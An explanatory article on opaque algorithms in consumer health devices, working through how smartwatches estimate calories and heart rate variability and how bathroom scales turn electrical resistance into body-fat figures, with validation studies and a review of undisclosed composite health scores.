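# Black-box algorithms in consumer health technology: undisclosed equations, hidden populations and the difficulty of auditing them

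## What makes a consumer health algorithm a black box?

Consumer health technology covers the watches, rings, bathroom scales and phone apps that people buy to track their own bodies. These products display figures for pulse, sleep, calories burned and body fat, and many now add a composite health score, a single number such as "readiness" or "recovery" that combines several measurements. Few of these figures come straight from a sensor. Software calculates the rest from sensor signals and information the owner enters, and the companies that write the software mostly keep the calculations to themselves. A calculation that a company owns and does not publish is called a proprietary algorithm. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (Lepley, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly one in three Americans regularly uses a wearable device, and warns against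 reading the displays as direct measurements, since most of the numbers are predictions.

Critics often call these algorithms black boxes. In engineering, a black box is a system that a person knows only by its inputs and outputs, and the term implies no criticism. A stereo designer, for example, can draw the amplifier chip as an empty rectangle with a wire on each side, because the job requires nothing more. People who apply the phrase to health devices are usually complaining that the company will not tell them what happens between input and output. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2015) notes in *The Black Box Society* that the phrase also means the data recorder in a plane, train or car. A smartwatch fits both meanings, because it records its wearer day and night and the wearer cannot tell how the recording becomes a score.

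### From the sensor to the screen

Suppose a watch shows 210 calories after a 45-minute walk. The watch estimated this figure from light and motion readings and the user's profile, without measuring energy expenditure. A laboratory would measure it by fitting the walker with a mask and analysing the oxygen going in and the carbon dioxide coming out.

Small green diodes on the back of the case emit the light, at a wavelength of about 530 nanometres. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the fine vessels of the skin, which changes how much light returns to a detector beside the diodes. This technique is called photoplethysmography (PPG). Software detects the peaks in the returning light, discards stretches that seem too noisy, and calculates a pulse rate from the spacing of the remaining peaks. A loose strap, a tattoo, sweat or a swinging arm can spoil the signal, and darker skin absorbs more of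 the green light.

Motion data comes mainly from an accelerometer, a chip that registers changes in speed along its axes. The device counts steps from the rhythmic swing of an arm and estimates the activity from the pattern of movement. A gyroscope measures rotation, and a satellite receiver measures distance and pace outdoors.

According to Apple's support pages, the watch also uses the height, weight, gender and age in the owner's profile to calculate calories, and Apple asks owners to keep these entries up to date. The Apple user guide also lists wheelchair status.

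The algorithm must then estimate a quantity that none of these inputs measures. Lepley and colleagues outline the usual approach. The software converts the motion signal into metabolic equivalents (METs), which express effort as a multiple of the energy a body uses at rest. It does this with either fixed thresholds for each type of activity or a statistical model trained on example data. It adjusts the result for intensity using heart rate. For the resting part, it estimates basal metabolic rate, the energy needed to stay alive, from the profile the user typed in.

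By a common convention one MET equals one kilocalorie (the "calorie" of food labels) per kilogram of body weight per hour. If the software rates the walk at 4 METs and the owner has entered a weight of 70 kg, then 4 × 70 × 0.75 hours gives 210. Had the owner entered 80 kg, the same walk with the same sensor readings would give 240, about 14 percent more. If the display leaves out the energy that the person would have used sitting still, the 210 shrinks to about 158. Actual products use more elaborate formulas than this one, and outsiders do not know which. The general form is easy enough to write down:

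calories = f(sensor signals, profile, past records; constants)

A prediction equation is a formula that uses what a device can measure to estimate something it cannot. Engineers set the equation's constants by fitting it to measurements from a group of people, called the calibration population. The maker can withhold the equation's form, its constants, the identity of the calibration population, or all three.

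A person's past records can affect the calorie estimate. The Apple guide explains that the more a person runs with the Workout app, the better the watch can estimate calories from aerobic exercise, because it gathers more data on that person's fitness. Two people with identical profiles could therefore take the same walk and get different totals. The formula can also change with the algorithm version, which is the software release that produced a reading.

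What each party can see along this path differs a good deal:

| Stage | Wearer | Outside researcher | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and motion signals | A flashing green light | Raw data from some models, little or none from others | The full signal, at least on its own test devices |
| Pulse and steps | The displayed figures | The same figures, to compare with laboratory equipment | The figures and the rules for discarding noisy signal |
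| Profile | Own entries | Participants' entries, which a study can vary on purpose | The entries and their weight in the formula |
| Formula, constants, calibration population | Nothing | Only what the maker publishes | All of it |
| Calories | The total | The total, plus a laboratory measurement if the study includes one | The total, plus any laboratory tests it has run |

The fourth row is the black box proper. Because it sits in the middle of the chain, an error in the final result is hard to trace to a particular stage. Lepley and colleagues consider separately whether a wearable's sensor captures the signal, whether the algorithm converts it correctly, whether the result represents the intended bodily quantity, and whether all of this holds outside a laboratory. A researcher with access to every stage can check these one at a time, but one who has only the final total may find it 20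 percent too high without knowing whether the pulse was wrong, the software misidentified the activity, or the resting formula suits that person badly.

### Two formulas called heart rate variability

Even a short formula can cause trouble when nobody names it. Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in time between successive heartbeats, usually in milliseconds, and it feeds into many readiness and recovery scores. Two formulas are in common use. SDNN is the standard deviation of the intervals between normal beats, so it describes how widely the intervals spread around their average. RMSSD is the root mean square of successive differences, and describes how much each interval differs from the one before it. For n intervals x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄:

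SDNN = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

RMSSD = √[ Σ(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² / (n − 1) ]

Five made-up intervals of 800, 840, 790, 850 and 820 milliseconds have a mean of 820. Their deviations from the mean are −20, 20, −30, 30 and 0, and the squares of these add up to 2,600. Dividing by 4 gives 650, and the square root is an SDNN of about 25 ms. RMSSD uses the changes between successive intervals, which are 40, −50, 60 and −30. Their squares add up to 8,600, dividing by 4 gives 2,150, and the square root is an RMSSD of about 46 ms.

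The same five beats thus have an "HRV" of 25 if it is calculated as SDNN, or 46 if it is calculated as RMSSD. There is also no fixed formula for converting one to the other. If the same intervals occurred in rising order (790, 800, 820, 840, 850), SDNN would not change, but RMSSD would fall to about 16. When a person changes brands and sees a different HRV, the cause may be a change in their body, a different sensor or only a different formula.

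The data used in either formula add a further complication. Clinicians compute HRV from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. An optical watch instead times pulse waves, which reach the wrist after a variable delay, so its result is properly called pulse rate variability. Lepley and colleagues consider this measure useful for following trends, particularly at rest or asleep, but reject it as a clinical substitute for the ECG version. Its accuracy also depends on the sensor's sampling rate, which users can't tell from the number on the screen. Lepley and colleagues report that the sensor needs to take roughly 100 to 200 samples a second to keep the error in these indices below 2 percent, and that the error exceeds 20 percent at 40 to 50 samples a second. At 50 samples a second, the readings are 20 ms apart, which is almost as much as the entire SDNN in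 the example.

### Bias and percentage error

Outsiders can still test a black box by comparing its output with a reference method, which is a trusted laboratory measurement. A validation is such a comparison in a stated group of people. The reference for pulse is an ECG with several leads, and the reference for sleep is polysomnography, which records brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. Reference methods also have errors, including mistakes by the experts who score polysomnography, so a disagreement may not be entirely due to the device.

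Validation studies report a device's disagreement with a reference measurement in two main ways, which are easy to confuse. Bias is the average of the device reading minus the reference reading, so positive and negative errors can cancel out. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) ignores the sign and averages the size of each error as a percentage of the reference value. Suppose four people burn 400, 500, 300 and 200 calories in a workout, and a watch shows 480, 400, 330 and 190. The errors are +80, −100, +30 and −10, which add up to zero, so the watch has no bias. But the percentage errors are 20, 20, 10 and 5, so the MAPE is almost 14 percent. A company could truthfully advertise zero bias even though two of the four customers got readings that were off by 20 percent.

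Calorie errors may cancel out in this way. Lepley and colleagues found that devices tend to underestimate expenditure in light and moderate activity and overestimate it in hard exercise, so a study that mixes the two may report a small bias even though the estimates are wrong in both. Errors for individual devices frequently exceed 10 to 20 percent, and no major brand has stayed consistently within 10 percent of the reference. The estimates are much worse for people who are overweight or obese. By contrast, the mean error for pulse at rest or in steady exercise is generally under 10 percent.

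Nautilus' *Your Smartwatch May Not be as Smart as You Think It Is* (2026) summarized the review as a rule of thumb that outputs farther from the sensor data are less accurate. The published error ranges fit this rule only roughly. Estimates of sweat loss, which is heavily modelled, are off by about 25 to 33 percent. But estimates of maximal oxygen uptake, a measure of aerobic fitness that also depends on extensive modelling, are off by about 5 to 13 percent, a smaller error than for calories and close to that for pulse. Distance from the sensor data is therefore a reason to doubt an output, but it cannot replace validation.

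### Latour's boxes and how they close

The term "black box" is also used in the sociology of science. In *Science in Action*, Bruno Latour (1987) took it from cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines and living things and drew a box in place of any machinery too complex to spell out. His opening example is a programmer in Paris in 1985 who switches on a minicomputer and calls up a picture of the DNA double helix. Both the computer and the helix are black boxes to him because he gives them no thought.

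Latour then goes back to when these questions were unsettled. In 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick could not tell whether DNA had two strands or three. In 1980 the computer was a tangle of cables and chips that its engineers could not keep running for more than a few seconds, and their company's management had already cancelled one such project. People risked their careers on these questions. Once the disputes were settled, DNA's structure and the computer became black boxes, and only their input and output mattered.

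In the glossary of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Bruno Latour defined blackboxing as the process by which the work of scientists and engineers is "made invisible by its own success". When a machine runs smoothly or a fact is settled, people who rely on it attend only to what goes in and what comes out. Paradoxically, science and technology therefore become more obscure as they succeed. The process can also be reversed. In an example from the same book, nobody notices an overhead projector during a lecture until it breaks down. People then notice its lens, its bulb and the repairmen gathered around it, until it is fixed and they stop noticing it again.

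Parts of a smartwatch fit this description very well. The accelerometer is finished engineering that the wearer doesn't need to think about, and so is the light sensor when the wearer is sitting still. *Pandora's Hope* remarks that each part inside a black box is itself a black box full of parts, and a smartwatch is a good example.

The calorie formula is a poor fit for the idea that a black box closes when a dispute ends. Researchers still argue about whether wearables can estimate energy expenditure, and reviews mostly say that they cannot do it well enough for decisions about an individual. Researchers can hardly begin to argue about a readiness score because, as Lepley and colleagues note, no gold standard exists to compare it with. In such cases, the company closed the box before anyone outside could dispute its contents.

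Access also differs. Latour's programmer can consult a textbook or the computer's manual whenever he wants to know more, but he leaves the boxes shut because he has other things to do. A nutritionist who wonders how a watch calculated 210 calories has no comparable reference to consult.

When a projector fails, it goes dark and everyone in the room notices, but a calorie formula that fails for a particular person goes on producing plausible numbers. Only a comparison with a reference method would reveal the error, and almost no wearer has a calorimeter at home. The kind of crisis that reopens the black box in *Pandora's Hope* may therefore never happen.

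A defender of the concept could reply that success need not mean accuracy. Millions of people buy these watches and act on the figures, which is the kind of support network that holds a black box together. Companies also have internal disputes, presumably including some about which formula to ship, and Latour's own computer story takes place inside a firm. He even describes someone opening a commercial black box. Tom West, who led the team building that minicomputer, slipped into a basement at night to pull the circuit boards out of a rival's machine, and was reassured by how complicated and expensive it looked. In that passage, the chip is "a black box sold to consumers" only until a competitor gets at it.

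These replies show that the idea can apply to a commercial product, but there is still a difference in who takes part in the argument. West could judge the rival machine from its boards. A smartwatch formula is software, perhaps running on a phone or a company server, so inspecting the circuitry would reveal little about its constants. Latour's definition explains why most people never ask about the inside of a watch, but not why those who ask get no answer.

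### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. A company may hide the algorithm on purpose. The reader may lack the training to understand it. Or the algorithm, typically one produced by machine learning, may work in a way that even its programmers cannot translate into reasons a person can follow.

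An algorithm can be opaque because it is secret, because users lack expertise or because the model is complex. Imagining that a maker publishes all its code helps to separate these causes. If the calorie formula is a line of arithmetic in age, weight and pulse, a statistician could quickly understand it, so secrecy was the only obstacle. The equation in a body-fat scale can be equally short. Most wearers still could not judge the formula, but others could do so for them, as doctors and journalists do with drug trials. If the code contains a trained network with a great many numerical weights, specialists could run and probe the model but could not point to any weight as the reason one wearer's night scored worse than another's. Lepley and colleagues report that machine-learning algorithms sort sleep into stages and are used in some calorie estimates, so the problem is real for these products.

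Pasquale distinguishes real secrecy, which hides information behind a barrier such as a lock or password, from legal secrecy, which obliges those who have the information to keep it private. When secrecy has failed, a firm can still use obfuscation, for example by answering a request with 30 million pages of documents. He calls the result of all three opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility". The word "remediable" implies that people created the obscurity and could undo it. He also argues that secrecy matters more than complexity at technology companies.

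He was writing in 2015 about search engines, credit scores and banks, so the claim needs some care when applied to watches. It seems right for a formula with a dozen constants, but at best half right for a trained sleep model. Even there, secrecy does separate harm. Even if nobody can interpret a model's weights, its makers could still disclose what signals it uses, whom they trained it on, how it performed against a reference method in each group, and when they last changed it.

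## What kind of equation does a body-fat scale hide?

Researchers have published many equations that estimate body fat, as bathroom scales do. *High-standard predictive equations for estimating body composition using bioelectrical impedance analysis* (Campa, Coratella and colleagues, 2024) collected 106 of them from 64 studies. Most manufacturers do not disclose the equations in their devices, according to *Bioimpedance* (Pita, Fernández and colleagues, 2026). But the published equations are short, often a single line of arithmetic with four or five constants, and anyone can work through them to see how much the result depends on those constants.

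### From electric current to body water

Bioelectrical impedance analysis (BIA) estimates body composition from the body's opposition to a small electric current. The owner stands barefoot on metal plates while the scale sends an alternating current of less than a thousandth of an ampere up one leg and down the other and measures the voltage between the feet. Dividing the voltage by the current gives the impedance, in ohms. Most of the impedance is resistance (R), which comes from the fluids that carry the current. The rest is reactance, which arises because cell membranes briefly store charge and delay the signal. Many equations ignore reactance and use only resistance, usually measured at 50 kilohertz.

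Salty water conducts electricity well, while fat and bone conduct it badly. Muscle contains a lot of water, so a muscular person has a lower resistance than a fatter person of the same height and weight. To get from resistance to an amount of water, the method treats the body as a cylinder of length L and cross-section A, filled with material of resistivity ρ:

R = ρ × L / A

The volume of a cylinder is L × A. Rearranging the first formula gives A = ρ × L / R, and so:

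volume = ρ × L² / R

If we use height (H) for length and assume the same resistivity for everyone, the volume of conducting fluid is proportional to H²/R, where R is resistance. The formula includes height because a long conductor resists more than a short one of the same thickness. If two men both measure 500 ohms but are 160 cm and 190 cm tall, their values of H²/R are 51 and 72, so the taller man should have about 40 percent more water.

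Fat-free mass, which is everything in the body except fat, is about 73 percent water in healthy adults, so H²/R tracks fat-free mass as well as water. The scale then subtracts its estimate of fat-free mass from weight and reports the remainder as fat. Because the scale does not measure fat directly, any error in fat-free mass produces an equal error in the fat figure, where it is proportionally larger. For a person with 60 kg of fat-free mass and 20 kg of fat, an error of 3 kg is 5 percent of the fat-free mass but 15 percent of the fat.

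A body is not a cylinder, and its trunk contributes only about 10 percent of its impedance although it holds nearly half of the conducting mass, according to Prado, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) in *Methodological standards for body composition assessment*. Foot-to-foot scales also have to extrapolate from the lower body to the rest. Dupertuis, Jimaja and colleagues (2025), in *Bioelectrical impedance analysis instruments*, note that such devices tend to overlook or underestimate excess abdominal fat. The physics therefore gives a useful index, but converting that index into kilograms requires data from real people.

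### How researchers fit the constants

Researchers measure each volunteer with both the electrical device and a reference method. The usual reference for fat-free mass is dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a whole-body scan that uses X-rays of two energies. Bone, lean tissue and fat absorb the two energies differently, so software can distinguish them. For body water, the volunteer drinks a known dose of labelled water and the laboratory measures how much the body has diluted it.

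The researchers then look for the formula that best predicts the reference result from the cheap measurements. A typical form is:

fat-free mass = a × H²/R + b × weight + c × age + d × sex + e

Sex is coded as 1 or 0. A statistical program chooses the values of a, b, c, d and e that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors, a procedure called regression. The constants are then fixed. A scale that uses this equation applies the pattern found in the volunteers to its buyer, without an X-ray scan.

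*Prediction of fat-free mass in young children using bioelectrical impedance spectroscopy* describes how such an equation was built, step by step, from data on 45 children aged three and a half. Weight alone predicted fat-free mass with a typical error of 0.61 kg. Adding the child's length reduced the error to 0.53 kg, and replacing length with length²/R reduced it to 0.42 kg. With sex and ethnicity included, the best equation had an error of 0.39 kg, compared with 0.47 kg for the best one without any electrical measurement. The electrical measurement clearly helped, but most of the accuracy came from measurements that need only a tape measure and an ordinary scale. The electrical measurement made more difference in the 66 overweight and obese adolescents of *Bioelectrical impedance analysis to estimate body composition, and change in adiposity*, where adding H²/R to sex and weight cut the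 error from 5.56 to 3.76 kg.

The adolescent study also shows that the data do not determine the constants precisely. The researchers split the sample into two groups of 33 and fitted the same equation to each. The coefficient of H²/R was 0.615 in one group and 0.578 in the other, and the final constant was 4.3 and 6.8. Yet for an 80 kg participant with an H²/R of 50 and a sex code of 0, the two equations predict 52.1 and 52.0 kg. A larger coefficient can offset a smaller constant, so different equations can give similar predictions for people near the middle of the group, but their predictions diverge for people far from it.

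An equation also depends on the reference method used to develop it. Campa and colleagues list equations by Scafoglieri and colleagues for lean tissue in the limbs of frail older Europeans, with one version for DXA scanners made by Hologic and another for those made by Lunar. The coefficient of weight is 0.060 in the Hologic version and 0.132 in the Lunar version.

A regression of this kind makes the errors average out to zero across the calibration population, but the error for any one person can still be large. Prado and colleagues give the example of a muscle-mass equation by Janssen and colleagues. The equation's average error against magnetic resonance imaging was only −0.02 kg, but the errors for individuals ranged from about −5.3 to +5.3 kg.

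### One man, four equations

These four published equations for adults come from the tables of Pita and colleagues and of Campa and colleagues. Height is in centimetres, weight in kilograms, age in years and resistance in ohms. Sex is coded as 1 for men and 0 for women.

Lukaski (1988): body water = 0.377 × H²/R + 0.140 × weight − 0.080 × age + 2.90 × sex + 4.65

Heitmann (1990), men: fat-free mass = 0.279 × H²/R + 0.245 × weight + 0.231 × H − 0.077 × age − 14.94

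Rush (2006), men: fat-free mass = 0.382 × H²/R + 0.167 × weight + 0.320 × H − 36.382

Hughes (2015): fat-free mass = 0.432 × H²/R + 0.269 × weight − 0.086 × age − 6.422 × (1 − sex) + 16.429

Suppose a man is 40 years old, 175 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, and has a resistance of 500 ohms between hand and foot, where all four equations expect it to be measured. His H²/R is 61.25. The Hughes equation gives 26.5 + 21.5 − 3.4 + 16.4, or 61.0 kg of fat-free mass, which leaves 19.0 kg of fat, or 23.8 percent of his weight. The Lukaski equation gives 38.6 litres of water, and dividing by 0.732, the usual water fraction of fat-free mass, gives 52.8 kg.

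| Equation | Calibration population | Fat-free mass | Body fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukaski | 110 American adults aged 20–73 | 52.8 kg | 34.0% |
| Rush | 110 Indian men aged 19–74 | 56.4 kg | 29.5% |
| Heitmann | 72 Danish adults aged 35–65 | 59.1 kg | 26.1% |
| Hughes | 147 Indigenous Australian adults, median body mass index 31 | 61.0 kg | 23.8% |

From the same electrical reading, the four equations give the same man body-fat estimates ranging from 24 to 34 percent. *Agreement Between Six Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis Devices and Dual-Energy X-Ray Absorptiometry* (Irwin, Aguiar Bonfim Cruz and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 25 percent for obesity in men, so he is obese according to three of the equations and just short of it according to the fourth. The highest and lowest estimates of his fat-free mass are 8 kg apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by 4 kg or more.

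The Lukaski result deserves some caution because the equation predicts body water, and the final step assumes that everyone's lean tissue contains the same proportion of water. Campa and colleagues reject this practice. Prado and colleagues put the proportion nearer 76 percent in people with a lot of fat, and using that number would raise the man's estimated body fat from 34.0 to 36.4 percent. Without Lukaski, the other three equations still differ by almost 6 percentage points.

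Even for published equations, two reviews disagree about the size of the calibration samples. Pita and colleagues give 110 people for the Lukaski equation and 147 for the Hughes equation, but Campa and colleagues give 53 and 96. Perhaps the smaller numbers leave out volunteers whom the researchers kept back to check the result. Given this disagreement, a company that gives a sample size in its brochure should probably also explain what the people in the sample were used for.

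Not every equation in this literature is about fat. The third one that Pita and colleagues tabulate, by Kyle and colleagues, estimates lean tissue in the arms and legs:

limb lean mass = 0.267 × H²/R + 0.058 × reactance + 0.095 × weight − 0.012 × age + 1.909 × sex − 4.211

An equation that leaves out the trunk can't produce a body-fat percentage, so a scale that shows both "muscle" and "fat" may use separate equations, each with its own calibration population.

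### How much comes from the profile

Pita and colleagues separate each equation into the part that depends on the electrical measurement and the part that does not. In the Hughes equation, weight, age, sex and the constant account for 34.5 of the invented man's 61.0 kg. Pita and colleagues warn against reading this proportion as a measure of statistical importance, and the electrical term also depends on height. Changing one input at a time shows the effects more clearly. A 10 percent higher resistance would raise his estimated body fat by 3 percentage points, while entering his sex as female would raise it by 8.

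The profile terms serve a legitimate purpose. Women have more fat than men on average, so an equation that ignored sex would be less accurate for both. But a person whose build is unusual for their age and sex gets an estimate that leans towards the average for that group, and the scale doesn't show by how much.

### What the published equations suggest about the hidden ones

In one case it is possible to look. Kurtoğlu, Eken and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Body Composition Analysis on Quality of Life*, printed the equations that Tanita, a Japanese manufacturer, supplied for a foot-to-foot analyser. The one for women, with Z for impedance and height in centimetres, is:

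fat-free mass = 13.96674 + 0.348613 × H²/Z + 0.168998 × weight

The men's version predicts body density, from which the device calculates fat, but it too uses only weight, height and impedance. So at least one commercial device uses the same kind of equation as the published ones. The paper does not describe the people whose data Tanita used to fit the equation, or report the equation's error. *Hand-to-Hand Model for Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis to Estimate Fat Free Mass* (Lu, Chiang and colleagues, 2016) is another exception to the secrecy. It develops an equation for a device held in both hands, and one of its co-authors was an employee of the Taiwanese maker Charder.

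The spread in the table above is good evidence that two scales can disagree badly even when their electronics work perfectly, but much weaker evidence of how far real scales disagree. None of the equations in the table is a brand's own, and companies may have fitted theirs to larger groups, or to groups more like their customers. Newer devices may also use more elaborate models. Publishing an equation doesn't make it accurate, either. In a weight-loss study described by Prado and colleagues, the device's proprietary equation and the Lukaski equation agreed best with the reference method, while a published equation designed for severe obesity did worse. The advantage of a published equation is that researchers can check whether it suits a particular group before relying on it.

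### Tests against X-ray scans

*Accuracy of Smart Scales on Weight and Body Composition* (Frija-Masson, Mullaert and colleagues, 2021) tested three scales then on sale against DXA scans at the Bichat hospital in Paris. The participants were adults referred for a scan by their doctors because of obesity or a chronic condition, such as kidney disease or long-term steroid treatment. Each patient stepped on one of the scales straight after the scan. The analysis covered 53 patients who used the Téfal Body Partner, 52 who used the Terraillon DietPack and 48 who used the Nokia Withings Body Cardio.

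All three scales measured weight accurately, with median errors of 0.3, 0 and 0.25 kg. They typically underestimated fat, with median errors of −2.2, −4.4 and −3.7 kg. The spread was more worrying, as a quarter of the patients who used the Body Cardio got a fat reading at least 8 kg too low. For muscle, the Body Partner and Body Cardio read 4.5 and 4.0 kg too high, and the DietPack read 6.6 kg too low.

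For every extra 10 kg of body weight, the fat error also moved about 0.7 kg downwards on the Body Partner and 1.8 kg upwards on the DietPack. Two regressions with different coefficients would be expected to produce this pattern, but Frija-Masson and colleagues could not check that explanation, and they mention foot position and bent legs as other possible causes. Each patient tried only one scale, so the study doesn't support a fair ranking of the three. Many of the patients also had conditions that disturb body water, which makes this a harder test than measuring healthy people at home.

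These models are old, but newer tests have found similar results. Irwin and colleagues compared five home devices and one clinical device, the InBody S10, with DXA in 77 adults aged 18 to 25. The participants had fasted for eight hours, and the researchers checked their hydration. The table gives errors (device minus DXA) in percentage points of body fat. The last column gives the range that should contain about 95 percent of individual errors.

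| Device | Average error | Range for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Omron | +2.2 | −5.5 to +9.9 |
| Renpho | −2.4 | −12.7 to +8.0 |
| InBody H20 | −2.7 | −11.2 to +5.7 |
| Triomph | −2.9 | −16.0 to +10.3 |
| Tanita | −3.2 | −9.8 to +3.5 |
| InBody S10 | −4.4 | −11.1 to +2.3 |

A person with 25 percent body fat could therefore see almost any number from 9 to 35 on the Triomph. Irwin and colleagues conclude that multi-frequency devices did better than single-frequency ones. Their results don't fully fit this conclusion, because the Tanita, a single-frequency scale, has the narrowest range in the table, and the clinical device has the largest average error.

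*Validity of Hand-to-Foot and Foot-to-Foot Consumer-Grade Bioimpedance Analysis* (Malladi, Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) tested two home devices sold under the GE brand on 83 healthy adults. Both read too low, by an amount that depended on how much fat the person had. *Body composition analysis using bioelectric impedance in Bissau* reports on 274 volunteers in Guinea-Bissau who used both an Omron and a Tanita scale. The median difference in body fat between the two was 2.6 points, with an interquartile range of 5.2. The researchers had no DXA scanner, so they couldn't determine which scale was more accurate.

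### Why a correlation of 0.99 is not 99 percent accuracy

Manufacturers tend to report their own tests differently. Withings compared its Body Scan scale with DXA in 80 people and published correlation coefficients, including 0.99 for total fat mass, but no average error or range of errors for individuals. It advertises the result as "99% reliability" and explains in a footnote that the percentage is based strictly on the correlation coefficient.

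Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. If a scale showed exactly half of everyone's true fat, its correlation with DXA would be a perfect 1. Irwin and colleagues found that the InBody S10 had the highest correlation with DXA of the six devices, but also the largest average error. Prado and colleagues say that correlation alone cannot establish accuracy. The Body Scan may well be accurate, but these figures don't show whether it is.

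Withings also says that its algorithms learned from millions of its own data points. An algorithm can learn what typical readings look like from customers' home scales, but to learn how much fat those customers had, it also needs reference measurements. Withings does not say how many of its data points included one.

### Does the trend survive a wrong equation?

The usual advice to owners is to ignore the number and watch the trend, and there is a sound argument for it. If a scale always reads 4 kg too low for a given person, the 4 kg cancels out when they subtract one month's reading from the next. Pita and colleagues accept this argument for stable errors. *Autonomous digital lifestyle intervention for obesity* reports a 24-week study in which participants measured their body composition at home, 78 percent of them with a Renpho scale. The researchers reasoned that keeping to one device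 would make individual trends reliable.

The equation also determines how a change in weight is divided between fat and lean tissue. Suppose the invented man loses 10 kg and his resistance stays at 500 ohms. The Hughes equation multiplies weight by 0.269, so it attributes 2.7 kg of the loss to lean tissue and 7.3 kg to fat. The Rush equation uses 0.167, so it attributes 1.7 kg to lean tissue and 8.3 kg to fat. In practice his resistance would probably change too and alter the split, but part of the result would still come from the equation's fixed multiplier for weight.

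Prado and colleagues say that tracking weight loss in people with obesity is still problematic, and that a scale which underestimates fat at the start can also underestimate how much of it a person loses. Malladi and colleagues found an error that varies with body fat, which would have this kind of effect. The trend is more reliable than a single reading, especially for someone whose weight is fairly steady, but it is least reliable for people who are losing a lot of weight, who have the most reason to look at it. Campa and colleagues point out that a company can also change the equation without telling users. A trend that spans such an update may show a change that didn't happen in the body.

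### Metabolic age and visceral fat ratings

Many scales also display figures such as "metabolic age", "body type" or a "visceral fat rating" (visceral fat is the fat around the organs). Prado and colleagues say that manufacturers typically derive these from body measurements and impedance, using opaque algorithms. The researchers accept that such ratings may keep people engaged, but reject treating a visceral fat rating as a measurement of visceral fat or comparing it with a scan.

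The electrical signal carries little information about visceral fat or bone mineral. Pita and colleagues explain that visceral fat is not a separate electrical compartment, so impedance cannot distinguish it from other fat. Bone conducts poorly and makes up a small part of the conducting volume, so a scale's bone mineral figure comes almost entirely from the regression. Pita and colleagues found no quantitative validation of either output, although clinical studies have used the bone figure as a main result.

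A visceral fat rating could in principle be compared with a scan, but no laboratory instrument measures metabolic age or the readiness score. A maker can define metabolic age however it likes.

### The case for releasing raw impedance

Expert groups have asked for access to raw values, such as resistance, reactance and impedance, a more modest request than disclosing the equations. Dupertuis and colleagues call this access essential for researchers and clinicians, so that they can apply an equation that suits their patients. Many companies withhold the raw values or provide them only in premium models. Prado and colleagues call this practice inappropriate and want the values provided at no extra cost.

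A dietitian who had the resistance reading could use a published equation instead of the built-in one. A researcher could recalculate ten years of readings with a single formula, even if the company had changed its own three times. Neither would need the company's constants, so disclosing the resistance would keep most of the trade secret protected, though pairs of raw values and displayed results would make the formula easier to work out.

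The benefit would be smaller at first for the cheapest scales. Resistance readings from different devices are not interchangeable, and the 26 equations that Campa and colleagues list for adults in the general population all come from hand-to-foot devices or from segmental ones, which measure the limbs and trunk separately. Putting a cheap scale's foot-to-foot reading into one of these equations would add a new error. Somebody would first have to measure a group of volunteers on the scale and in a DXA scanner, then fit an equation for that model. A university could do this in a few weeks, but only if the scale reported its resistance readings.

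## What do manufacturers publish, and what do they withhold?

Raw impedance is only one of the things a maker could release. For any figure on a screen, whether it is calories, body fat or readiness, an outsider would want to know six things:

1. The inputs, meaning the sensor signals, profile entries and past records that go into the calculation.
2. How the device measures each input, including when, how often and with which formula.
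3. The weights, or the trained model, that turn the inputs into a result.
4. The calibration population, with its size and its make-up by age, sex, build, skin colour and health.
5. The algorithm version, and which devices and dates it covers.
6. Validation results against a reference method, including the spread of individual errors and the errors in each group of people.

Manufacturers usually publish the inputs to their equations, which also serve as advertising, but seldom publish the weights. Tanita is an exception, having supplied the equations for one of its analysers. An owner who only wants to know how far to trust the number needs just the validation results, but a researcher who wants to repeat or correct the calculation also needs the inputs and weights.

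### Fourteen scores from ten makers

By early 2025, ten major makers of wearables offered 14 composite health scores. WHOOP had three (Recovery, Strain and Stress Monitor), Garmin had Body Battery and Training Readiness, and Oura had Readiness and Resilience. Fitbit, Polar, Samsung, Suunto, Ultrahuman, Coros and Withings had one each.

Reviewers searched the makers' manuals, white papers, patents and app screens but could not find an exact formula for any of the 14 scores. They had picked the makers from a market-share ranking and added scores from published research. To qualify, a score had to combine several signals, describe general health or readiness, and come with some public information about how it worked. The last condition makes the result more striking, because it ruled out makers that published nothing. The reviewers also meant to exclude scores tied to training load, but they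 kept Training Readiness and Strain.

The scores use much the same inputs. Of the 14 scores, 12 use heart rate, 12 use heart rate variability, 11 use resting heart rate, 10 use physical activity and 10 use sleep duration. Only four use body temperature. Most of these data come from two sensors, the light sensor and the accelerometer.

Some makers describe their inputs in more detail than others. Google, which owns Fitbit, names HRV, recent sleep and resting heart rate as the inputs to its readiness score. *Training Readiness*, a page of Garmin's owner's manual, lists seven factors, including stress over the last three days and dives in the last 24 hours. Garmin also explains that the score disappears for a day after a dive longer than 3 minutes and deeper than 4.6 metres, but it doesn't disclose how many points a bad night's sleep takes off the score.

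Two scores with the same inputs can still disagree badly if their weights differ. In the simplest kind of composite, the software rates each input from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average:

score = w₁ × HRV rating + w₂ × pulse rating + w₃ × sleep rating

Suppose a woman sleeps well but has a low HRV, and her ratings are 40 for HRV, 70 for resting pulse and 90 for sleep. With weights of 85, 5 and 10 percent, her score is 34 + 3.5 + 9, or about 47. With weights of 20, 30 and 50 percent, it is 8 + 21 + 45, or 74. On WHOOP's colour scale, 47 would be yellow and 74 would be green.

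Heart rate variability (HRV) reportedly makes up about 85 percent of WHOOP's Recovery score, which is the closest any of these manufacturers comes to a known weight for an input. Fitbit and Polar only rank their inputs. Fitbit puts HRV and sleep ahead of resting heart rate, and Polar puts its heart measurements ahead of sleep.

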